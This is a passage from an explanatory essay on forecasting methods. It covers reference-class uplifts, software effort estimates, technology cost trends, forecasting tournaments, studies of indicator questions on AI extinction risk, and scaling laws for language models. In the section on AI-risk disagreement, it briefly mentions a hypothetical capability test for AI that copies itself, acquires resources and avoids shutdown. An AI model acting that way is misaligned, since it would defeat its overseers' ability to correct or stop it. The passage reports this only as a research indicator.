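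Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the idea in 1979, and Kahneman developed it with Dan Lovallo in 2003. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned it into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. Planners collect similar completed projects, find the distribution of their overruns, and place the new project within it. They can then estimate the new project's overrun without knowing which part will go wrong.

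Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives an example for British rail. For a project initially estimated at £4 billion, planners who accept a 50% risk of an overrun should add £1.6 billion, and those who accept only a 10% risk should add £2.7 billion. These margins imply that half of the comparable projects overran by more than about 40%, and a tenth by more than about 68%.

In the ten-subsystem example, a limit with a 50% risk needs no margin, because the estimates are right on average. The railway needs a 40% margin for the same risk. Most of its margin corrects a bias in the original estimates, and only the last £1.1 billion protects against a worse outcome than usual. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) explains that British official guidance used reference classes to set its "optimism bias uplifts".

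That report contrasts the subjective inside view with an outside view based on objective data. The distinction is less sharp in practice because someone has to choose the reference class. Prince's figures for NASA show how much that choice can matter. Average growth in development cost was 37% for missions grouped around 2005, 23% for those around 2011 and 5% for those around 2014. A forecaster in 2015 could have defended an uplift close to any of these. The last step of the procedure also requires the judgment that the method is meant to avoid, because the forecaster must decide whether the new project is riskier than the rest of its class.

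*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, acknowledges that choosing a reference class "involves both art and science" and that valid data are hard to obtain. It also says that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent, but describes such cases as likely to be very rare. They may be less rare among new technical systems, where the reference class is often either tiny or so broad that it hardly resembles the project.

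An uplift calculated from past projects can also change how people behave. If promoters know that a ministry will add 40% to their figure, they have a reason to submit a lower one, and the uplift could then be too small. Like NASA's project managers, contractors who know that the budget includes the extra money have less reason to save it, so the uplift could become self-fulfilling.

### Software estimates from the top and from the bottom

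Evidence from software suggests that forecasters need very similar precedents to forecast the whole directly. For *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen hired seven estimation teams from a large consultancy, each with a project manager and one or two developers. The teams estimated two real projects, one that had just finished and one that was a few weeks from completion. Each team estimated one project bottom-up, by adding up estimates of its activities, and the other top-down, by judging its total effort directly.

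| | Actual hours | Bottom-up estimates | Average error | Top-down estimates | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1,340 | 1,054 to 1,920 | 23% | 540 to 2,200 | 45% |
| Project B | 766 | 760 to 1,168 | 31% | 860 to 1,600 | 55% |

Bottom-up estimates had about half the average error of top-down ones on both projects. Jørgensen recorded the teams' discussions on video and found that top-down estimates seemed accurate only when someone remembered a very similar project. Teams were poor at adapting their experience of less similar projects. He advises companies to estimate bottom-up unless they have a closely matching past project.

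Each group had only three or four estimates, so these averages could easily change in a larger study, and Jørgensen didn't test their significance. The bottom-up teams also had about 90 minutes, while the top-down teams had about 60. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one, bottom-up estimates were more optimistic and less accurate. Connolly and Dean ran two experiments, and bottom-up estimation helped in one and made no difference in the other.

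Top-down estimation in this study is also a weak form of the outside view. Flyvbjerg's method needs a distribution of recorded outcomes. The teams instead searched their memories for one or two comparable projects, because the company's database was hard to use. A standard uplift for overruns would have made most of these estimates worse, because ten of the 14 were already too high. Jørgensen suggests that both projects were smaller than the company's usual work, and that the teams' estimates were therefore biased towards the usual size.

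The teams' ranges were much too narrow with either method. On average, the teams gave an 86% probability that the actual effort would fall between their minimum and maximum, but it fell there only 43% of the time. Splitting the work into activities improved the central estimate but didn't help the teams judge how wrong it might be.

Formal models aren't an obvious solution. Jørgensen's later review, *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (2007), found that experts were more accurate on average than models in 10 of 16 studies.

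### How errors grow in a technology trend

For some technologies, forecasters have a long series of measured costs and can calculate a margin from how erratic that series has been. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K.

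Shocks accumulate because each one permanently changes the level from which the next year starts. A forecaster who fits a straight line through the logarithms and treats each year's deviation as temporary will therefore give too narrow a range for distant years.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it t years ahead. There are two sources of error:

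1. Future shocks add up. After t years, their total variance is K²t.
2. The estimated drift is slightly wrong. Its variance is K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its variance is K²t²/m.

Together they give

variance of the error in log cost = K² × (t + t²/m)

With K = 0.2 and m = 10, the variance five years ahead is 0.04 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.55 in natural logarithms, which corresponds to a factor of e⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.7. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8 and the factor is 2.4. Half of the ten-year variance comes from future shocks and half from not knowing the true trend.

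More data reduces only the estimation error. Thirty yearly changes would reduce the factor for a ten-year forecast from 2.4 to 2.1, and even an infinitely long record would leave it at 1.9.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by making forecasts as if from various dates in the past. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast's length much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size.

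They attribute the difference to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Their results fit well if 63% of each shock reappears in the following year's change. The table applies both versions to the same example, treating K as known.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Shocks that partly carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
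| 5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

These factors cover one standard deviation, or about two outcomes in three. For an 80% range ten years ahead, the forecaster would need a factor of 3.1 in each direction if shocks are independent and 4.6 if they carry over.

The 63% is less reliable than it looks because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors they had found. When they estimated the carry-over from the individual cost series, the average was only 25%, too little to explain the errors. The higher figure may also reflect something else the model leaves out, such as changes in the underlying trend.

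Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no statistically significant improvement across the full record. One was nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results didn't depend on which data they included, but the test is still better evidence about technologies already known to improve than about new ones.

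K was about 0.02 for American milk, 0.15 for solar modules, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. If a forecast is based on ten yearly changes and the shocks are independent, the one-standard-deviation margin five years ahead would be 6% for milk and a factor of almost ten for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster generally had larger shocks, so their forecasts tend to need wider margins.

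A forecast with a wide margin can still be useful. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond's model implies a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.8. Farmer and Lafond still put the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at only about 5%.

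### Experts and models on energy costs

Expert forecasts of technology costs usually have no such error formula. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges. Jørgensen's software teams made the same mistake over much shorter periods.

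In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked expert and model forecasts from various past years against costs in 2019. They covered six energy technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and observed costs. Some of their models made cost depend on time, as Farmer and Lafond's does. Others used Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

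Overall, the models did better than the experts. Their ranges included the observed cost more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it. Meng and colleagues also compared 2030 forecasts for ten technologies and found that the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Given the experts' record, that is a reason to widen their ranges.

But the costs of nearly all the technologies fell below both the expert and the model forecasts. Meng and colleagues think this was probably caused by structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A model fitted only to past costs can't account for a new policy. Farmer and Lafond had found a slight bias in the opposite direction, with progress slower than predicted in their longest forecasts, so forecasters can't fix the problem by always adjusting the trend in the same direction.

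If one policy makes several technologies cheaper at once, their forecast errors will also be correlated, like those for the masses of a spacecraft's subsystems. Meng and colleagues want future models to account for this. The correlation matters for forecasts of whole energy systems. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), for example, used forecasts of individual technologies to estimate that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars. Treating the errors for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries as independent would make the range around the savings too narrow.

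## Can forecasts of narrow questions inform broad ones?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, but forecasters can predict narrower events that happen sooner. These forecasts help with the broad question only if they are accurate and knowing the narrow outcomes would change the probability of the broad one. Forecasting tournaments have produced a lot of evidence about accuracy, but there is much less evidence about the connection between narrow questions and broad ones.

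### The ACE tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament. The aim was to make intelligence forecasts much more accurate by finding better ways to collect and combine people's judgments, according to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*. Typical questions were whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year, or whether Tunisia's president would flee into exile within six months. Over four years, participants made more than a million forecasts on 500 questions, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*.

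The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It combined people's forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records, and then moved the result away from 50%. This adjustment helps when each person has only part of the evidence, because an average of their probabilities tends to be too cautious. IARPA (2017) highlighted another finding when it released the project's data: the average forecast of the people with the best records was more accurate than individual forecasters.

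Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analyzed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They used the Brier score without the factor of 2, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and had given a random subset an hour of training on topics such as base rates. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.189, and trained people in teams averaged 0.136. The "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's participants, averaged 0.093, about the score for always putting 70% on the correct answer. They generally stayed ahead in later years, so their lead wasn't just luck.

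These forecasts were made an average of 76 days ahead. The year 2100 is about 350 times as far away. IARPA chose questions that mattered to foreign policy, but judges had to be able to settle each one, so the tournament didn't test forecasts of broad outcomes or whether the narrow answers helped anyone with broader questions. A later IARPA program, ForeST, collected forecasts of hundreds of events in science and technology, but its questions were narrow too.

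### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs' written report gave the plan "a fair chance of success", which President Kennedy took to mean good odds. Analysts often defend such wording by arguing that world politics is too complex for finer distinctions.

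To test that argument, Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. Seven bands match a common set of verbal labels, from "remote" to "almost certain", three match low, moderate and high confidence, and two match phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true. The table shows how much rounding worsened each group's score on the median question.

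| Group | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Better forecasters lost more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into bands, so their finer distinctions contained real information. The percentage losses for superforecasters look large partly because their original scores were close to zero. A 2% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to the midpoint of one of three bands turns it into 16.7%, which scores 0.028. That is about 70 times worse but still good.

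The evidence is weakest for low probabilities, which many people give to the broad outcomes they worry about most. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast below about 14% to 7%, the median score got slightly better for all participants but 32% worse for superforecasters. Ordinary forecasters may therefore gain little by distinguishing 3% from 6%. The test was also a simulation, because participants had made all their forecasts in numbers and hadn't tried to express the same judgments in words.

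### From metrics to scenarios

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, built a forecasting platform called Foretell to avoid the trade-off between rigour and relevance. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes the platform's method.

1. Describe a scenario three to seven years ahead. In "Domestic & Securitized", one of three scenarios for 2025, US-China tensions rise, the economy worsens, and the American AI industry relies more on military money.
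2. Break the scenario into predictors, the nearer-term trends that would lead to it. Rising US-China tension is one.
3. Choose metrics for each predictor. For tension, these were US-China trade, visas for highly accomplished Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
4. Show forecasters the history of each metric and ask for future values. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, who predicted $505 billion of trade in 2021.
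5. Measure the departure from trend. A statistical projection of past trade gave $647 billion, with a 95% confidence interval $156 billion wide. The crowd's forecast was $142 billion lower, and 142 / 156 = 0.9.
6. Average the departures into an index. The four metrics scored 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, with positive numbers meaning more tension, so the index was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace a tenth would raise it to 0.8.

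Dividing by the width of the interval puts steady and erratic metrics on the same scale, so a departure of a given size counts for more when the metric has been steady.

Page and colleagues compared the predictors with each scenario by eye. The crowd expected more tension and more military spending on AI. These forecasts favored "Domestic & Securitized" and a second scenario in which tensions rise while the AI industry booms. They counted against "Virtually Integrated", in which tensions ease and companies rely on remote workers around the world. Page and colleagues did not calculate a score for each scenario because they thought that would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting the metrics.

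Their own figures show how large that problem could be. The predictor for remote work had only one metric, the share of software jobs open to remote workers. The crowd, forecasting during the COVID-19 pandemic, put that share 5.2 interval widths above trend. If each scenario's score is the simple average of its predictors, with departures in its favor counted as positive, Virtually Integrated comes first with +0.9 and Domestic & Securitized last with −0.9, so this one metric would have reversed the conclusion.

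### How the crowd did on 16 metrics

CSET later checked the forecasts for the first 16 metrics to resolve. For US-China trade in 2020, the statistical projection was $635 billion, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. Each error is the distance from the actual figure divided by the width of the interval, which was $151 billion here, so the crowd's error was 0.3 and the projection's was 0.5. Across all 16 metrics, the average error was 0.34 for the crowd and about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd was more accurate on eight metrics and less accurate on three. On each of the other five, the crowd's error and the projection's were within 0.1 of each other.

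Sixteen metrics are too few to show how large the crowd's advantage is. Some questions also stayed open during the period they asked about, although CSET found that this made no material difference in the cases it checked. The pandemic probably also made the projections easier to beat, because forecasters could take it into account, while the projections came from a formula fitted to earlier years.

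The crowd's errors matter more for the scenarios than its average does. The crowd expected the Pentagon's AI contracts and grants to be well above trend, but both were below it. Rising military spending on AI was one of the two predictors used to conclude which scenarios were most likely. The crowd also expected funding for facial recognition companies and media controversy about the technology to stay on trend, but both fell sharply.

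None of this tests whether the metrics predict the scenarios. Page and colleagues describe the scenarios as complex and not directly observable, so even now that 2025 has passed, people could agree on every metric and still disagree about which scenario came closest to what happened.

### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

CSET also tried the approach on a policy debate about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. It interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, then divided them into those who expected the relationship to improve over five years and those who expected it to stay the same or get worse. Both groups forecast related metrics, as did nearly 400 Foretell users, who made over 2,700 forecasts.

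The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics. The optimists expected big technology companies to earn more revenue and win more valuable military contracts, and they expected fewer Americans to have low confidence in the military. The crowd's forecasts were closer to the other group's on all three. If the optimists based their view on those forecasts, they had reason to reconsider it. With only 17 people, though, the pattern may just mean that some of them were more optimistic about everything.

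The groups also disagreed about what one of these trends would mean. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, and nobody in the other group did. A good forecast of companies' revenue can't settle that disagreement, because those optimists would treat high revenue as evidence of a better relationship, while someone in the other group could accept the same figure without changing their mind.

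### How much one answer can reveal

The value of an indicator question depends on how much each possible answer would change the forecast and how likely that answer is. Suppose a forecaster gives a broad outcome a 5% chance. An indicator question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes", which would raise the 5% to 15%. A "no" would lower it to 2.5%. These numbers are consistent, because

(20% × 15%) + (80% × 2.5%) = 5%

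If the average came to 7%, the forecaster would already expect to become more worried and would have to change at least one of the numbers.

A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 here. Knowing the outcome would remove all of that variance. Knowing the indicator's answer removes an amount equal to the average squared change in the probability:

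0.2 × (0.15 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.05)² = 0.0025

That is 0.0025 / 0.0475, or about 5%, of the variance that knowing the outcome would remove. Most of the uncertainty remains even though one answer could triple the probability, because the likely answer is "no", which changes the forecast by only 2.5 percentage points. A forecaster who used the seven verbal labels would give 5% and 2.5% the same label.

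An indicator that could raise the forecast further can still be less informative. If a "yes" would raise the forecast to 50% but had only a 1% chance of happening, answering the question would remove 4.3% of the variance. An indicator with a 20% chance of "yes", like the original one, could remove at most 21%. It would do so if the broad outcome were impossible without a "yes", in which case a "yes" would raise the forecast to 25% and a "no" would lower it to zero.

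The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, measures a narrow question's value by how much its answer is expected to improve a logarithmic score, as a percentage of the improvement from knowing the outcome. On that measure, the original example is worth 10%, about twice the share of variance it removes. The difference can be much larger for rarer outcomes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. An indicator with a 20% chance of "yes" would raise that to 3.37% if the answer were "yes" and lower it to 0.41% if it were "no". The indicator is worth 9.5% on the logarithmic measure but removes only 1.4% of the variance. The logarithmic measure suits extreme risks better, but the two kinds of percentage aren't comparable.

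### Asking experts for better indicators

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the logarithmic measure to test whether interviews with experts produce better indicators than popular forecasting websites do. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then proposed events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot, usually at three dates along a path to extinction. The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution rules.

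Eight superforecasters estimated the chance that each question would resolve "yes" and the chance of extinction if it did. They spent about a minute on each question and about 20 minutes on each of a shorter list. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but this wasn't statistically significant.

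Even the best questions had low scores. The top one, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, was 6.3% as informative as knowing whether extinction would happen. The best question for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would cut off large numbers of people from their money, the vote, free movement, the internet, or housing and jobs. The best popular question, at 0.3%, was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI.

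The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the interviews. Nine of the 13 new questions had passed a screening round that relied partly on quick judgments by the same eight superforecasters, while the popular questions had only needed to attract users. Screening can't explain the whole difference, because the highest-scoring question had originally failed it. The popular questions were also a weak baseline, because their writers weren't necessarily trying to inform forecasts of extinction.

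With eight people, one strong opinion can also greatly change an average. McCaslin and colleagues say this happened with the best question for 2030, and that for every question at least one person would have learned little or nothing from the answer. The eight people's average probability of extinction was only 0.25%, compared with 17% among 11 experts who rated some of the same questions. All the experts were worried about AI and all eight people in the other group were skeptical, so the study can't show whether the groups valued different questions because of expertise or because of their views on risk.

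Whether an event raises or lowers a forecast can also depend on details. On average, the experts thought the 2030 event would make extinction about twice as likely. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study objected that such a shock might make governments act and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast on each question. It added that in another study, a largely overlapping group had said a series of worsening AI disasters would lower their estimate of the risk, mostly for the reason the commenter gave.

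All these scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that further research could check whether forecasters actually do when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

### Two camps that hardly moved

In the other study, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It followed a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

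Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they heard. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, for example, cited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of the language model GPT-4.

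The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

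Ten questions that each removed 5% of the remaining gap would together close about 40% of the original gap. In practice they would probably close less, because many would cover related abilities, so their answers would overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how correlated the questions are. The most informative questions also differed between the groups. Skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

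The institute suggests that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would settle much, because if it existed they would already disagree less. This doesn't hold when they disagree about how the question will resolve. Suppose two people both give a catastrophe a 40% chance if some event happens by 2030 and no chance if it doesn't, but one puts the event at 90% and the other at 10%. Their forecasts of a catastrophe are 36% and 4%, and the gap will disappear in 2030, when both know whether the event happened. The study found little disagreement of that kind. The groups differed mainly about what would happen after 2030, and no near-term question could resolve that directly.

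### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Organisers can score forecasters against one another when a question won't resolve for decades. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters and earns more the closer they get. In a 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores.

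Suppose Clara thinks the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is 3%. She can't see the other group's forecasts, but she knows its members are capable and have the same incentive to think carefully. Unless she expects them to make a particular mistake, her own estimate is also her best guess at their median, so she has a reason to work hard and answer honestly. If their median is 4%, the organisers can score her against it within days instead of waiting until 2100.

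The incentive fails when Clara knows something the others don't. If she has found an error in a widely quoted estimate of 10% and expects the other group to repeat it, she will earn more by answering 10% than by giving her real view. Two groups that share a bias could also agree closely and both score well.

The result also depends on which group the organisers choose. At the end of FRI's study, a forecaster matched with the concerned group would have scored perfectly by answering 20%, and one matched with the skeptics by answering 0.12%. Neither answer would be evidence of which group was right. Organisers can at least ask forecasters for their own probabilities as well as their estimates of the group's, as McCaslin and colleagues did when they asked superforecasters to estimate experts' probabilities. This helps to separate misunderstanding from disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found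 that the two camps could summarise each other's arguments well but still ended up about 20 percentage points apart.

Organisers could test reciprocal scoring on near-term questions by scoring one group against real outcomes and another against its peers, then comparing their accuracy. If the second group were as accurate as the first, that would be good evidence that the incentive works, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100, where both groups might rely on the same untested assumptions.

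## Are AI models more predictable on average than on single tasks?

A company that is about to train a large language model can predict how well the model will perform and check the prediction when training ends. The target can be narrow, such as the score on one benchmark, or aggregate, such as the average score on many benchmarks or the average error over billions of words.

### Why training loss falls smoothly

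A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. Training loss is the average over a huge number of tokens, so the variation between individual tokens mostly cancels out.

A scaling law is a formula for how a model improves as its developers use more computing power, or "compute". The most common one for loss is

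loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no amount of training can get below. Researchers fit the constants to small models and then use the formula to predict a large one. Compute is proportional to N × D. If developers divide it well between the two, each tenfold increase cuts the part of the loss above the floor by the same percentage.

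Suppose the floor is 1.70, a small model has a loss of 2.70, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the excess. The next three losses are 2.40, 2.19 and 2.04.

A forecaster who knows only the first three losses has to calculate the floor from them, and small measurement errors can change the result a lot. Measuring the third loss as 2.22 would give a floor of 1.95, while measuring it as 2.16 would give 1.20. The forecasts for the next tenfold increase would then be 2.11 and 1.97, on either side of the right answer. After three tenfold increases, they would be 2.01 and 1.69. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found this problem in real models. Scaling laws fitted to separate samples of training runs agreed near the data, but their floors varied wildly.

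They also found that poor tuning can hide a scaling law completely. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. About 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A researcher who tries four settings at each size therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller models and a 73% chance for the larger ones. The smaller models will tend to look worse than they should, which exaggerates the benefit of scaling up. With 256 settings per size, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million.

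### From loss to a test score

People who use a model care about what it can do, and they can't learn that from a loss of 2.04. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a two-step method to forecast benchmark scores. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% as much compute as training the two large ones.

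1. Predict the "task loss" from the number of parameters and training tokens. This is the model's loss on the correct answers to one benchmark, and the formula has the same form as the one for training loss.
2. Predict accuracy from the task loss. Weak models guess at random and strong ones approach 100%, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + eᵏ⁽ᴸ⁻ᴹ⁾)

Here L is the task loss, M is the loss at the middle of the curve, b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, and k sets how steep the curve is. For a test with four options, b might be 25% and a might be 75%. If k is 8 and M is 1.0, cutting the loss from 1.5 to 1.4 raises accuracy from 26% to 28%, while cutting it from 1.0 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 63% to 77%. An error in the first step therefore changes the predicted accuracy only slightly on the flat parts of the curve but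 a lot on the steep part.

The table gives relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the middle column, Bhagia and colleagues used the model's actual loss as the input to the second step.

| Benchmark | Loss (step 1) | Accuracy from true loss (step 2) | Accuracy from both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
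| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The two errors partly cancelled on Social IQa and added up on ARC-Challenge. On OpenBookQA, loss was easy to predict but accuracy wasn't, so a forecaster who had checked only the loss predictions would have been far too confident.

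The second step can fail even with a perfect loss forecast because accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. For example, one HellaSwag question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog and offers four endings. The model chooses the ending with the lowest loss. If training makes the correct ending more probable but makes a wrong one even more probable, the task loss improves and the model gets the question wrong. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes wrong answers into account. It improved forecasts on some benchmarks but raised the forecast error on MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, from 1.3% to 18.3%.

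Predicting accuracy in one step, directly from parameter and token counts, was much worse, with an average error of more than 30 percentage points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more success with a direct method. It finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. That condition may explain the disagreement, since Bhagia and colleagues' small models had 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter, while their two large ones had roughly 380 and 570.

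### Tasks that jump, stall or get worse

The S-shaped curve applies only if a lower loss always means a higher score. Some tasks show inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. Others are emergent, meaning that models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly. On emergent tasks, a forecaster who has only small models sees a flat line and can't tell whether or when it will rise.

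Scoring rules can produce such jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, will answer about 0.1% of questions correctly. At 80% per token it will answer about 11% correctly, and at 95%, about 60%. Per-token accuracy may therefore have risen steadily for years while the score stayed near zero.

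Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common irregular curves are. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The fit was close for 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, the score got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to fit.

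They also found that small changes in the set-up could alter the trend:

- On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a collection called RedPajama did better at a given loss than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages. This was true when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed, probably because RedPajama contains more code and so lowers the loss on code without helping with conversation.
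- Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses. A trend appeared in a study with a wider range.

The 39% figure probably underestimates the share of tasks that can be forecast. It counts a task as irregular if performance jumps, although the two-step method's S-shaped curve could fit the jump if some of the small models had started to improve. The BoolQ result also came from having too few kinds of model, not from the task. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome some of these problems. But a developer planning a training run would have had to know in advance which 18 tasks would scale regularly, and the CommonsenseQA example suggests that another team's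 clean curve isn't a reliable guide.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the flat part of the curve by adding hints of increasing strength to the questions. Accuracy rises smoothly with hint strength, even for models that score near zero without hints. Researchers can then fit one curve for accuracy against both model size and hint strength, and use it to predict how a larger model will score without hints. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models' scores without hints predicted too high a score.

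### What an average loss leaves out

Two models can have the same average loss and different abilities. Suppose a test sentence contains one easy token and one hard one. The first model gives each a probability of 50%, so its average loss is 0.69. The second gives the easy token 100% and the hard one 25%, which results in the same average loss. If the hard token is the answer to a sum, the first model is twice as likely to get it right.

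Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tried to use this lost information. They trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks. Some scores improved steadily with training, while others levelled off or got worse. For each training run, the network took as input the scores from the first 20% and the separate losses on 256,000 words, then predicted the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on average loss, even though those curves used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

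That is a reduction of 44%, but most of it didn't come from the word-level losses. Hu and colleagues also trained one version of the network that saw only average losses and another that saw no losses at all. Averaging their published results for ten well-known benchmarks gives these errors:

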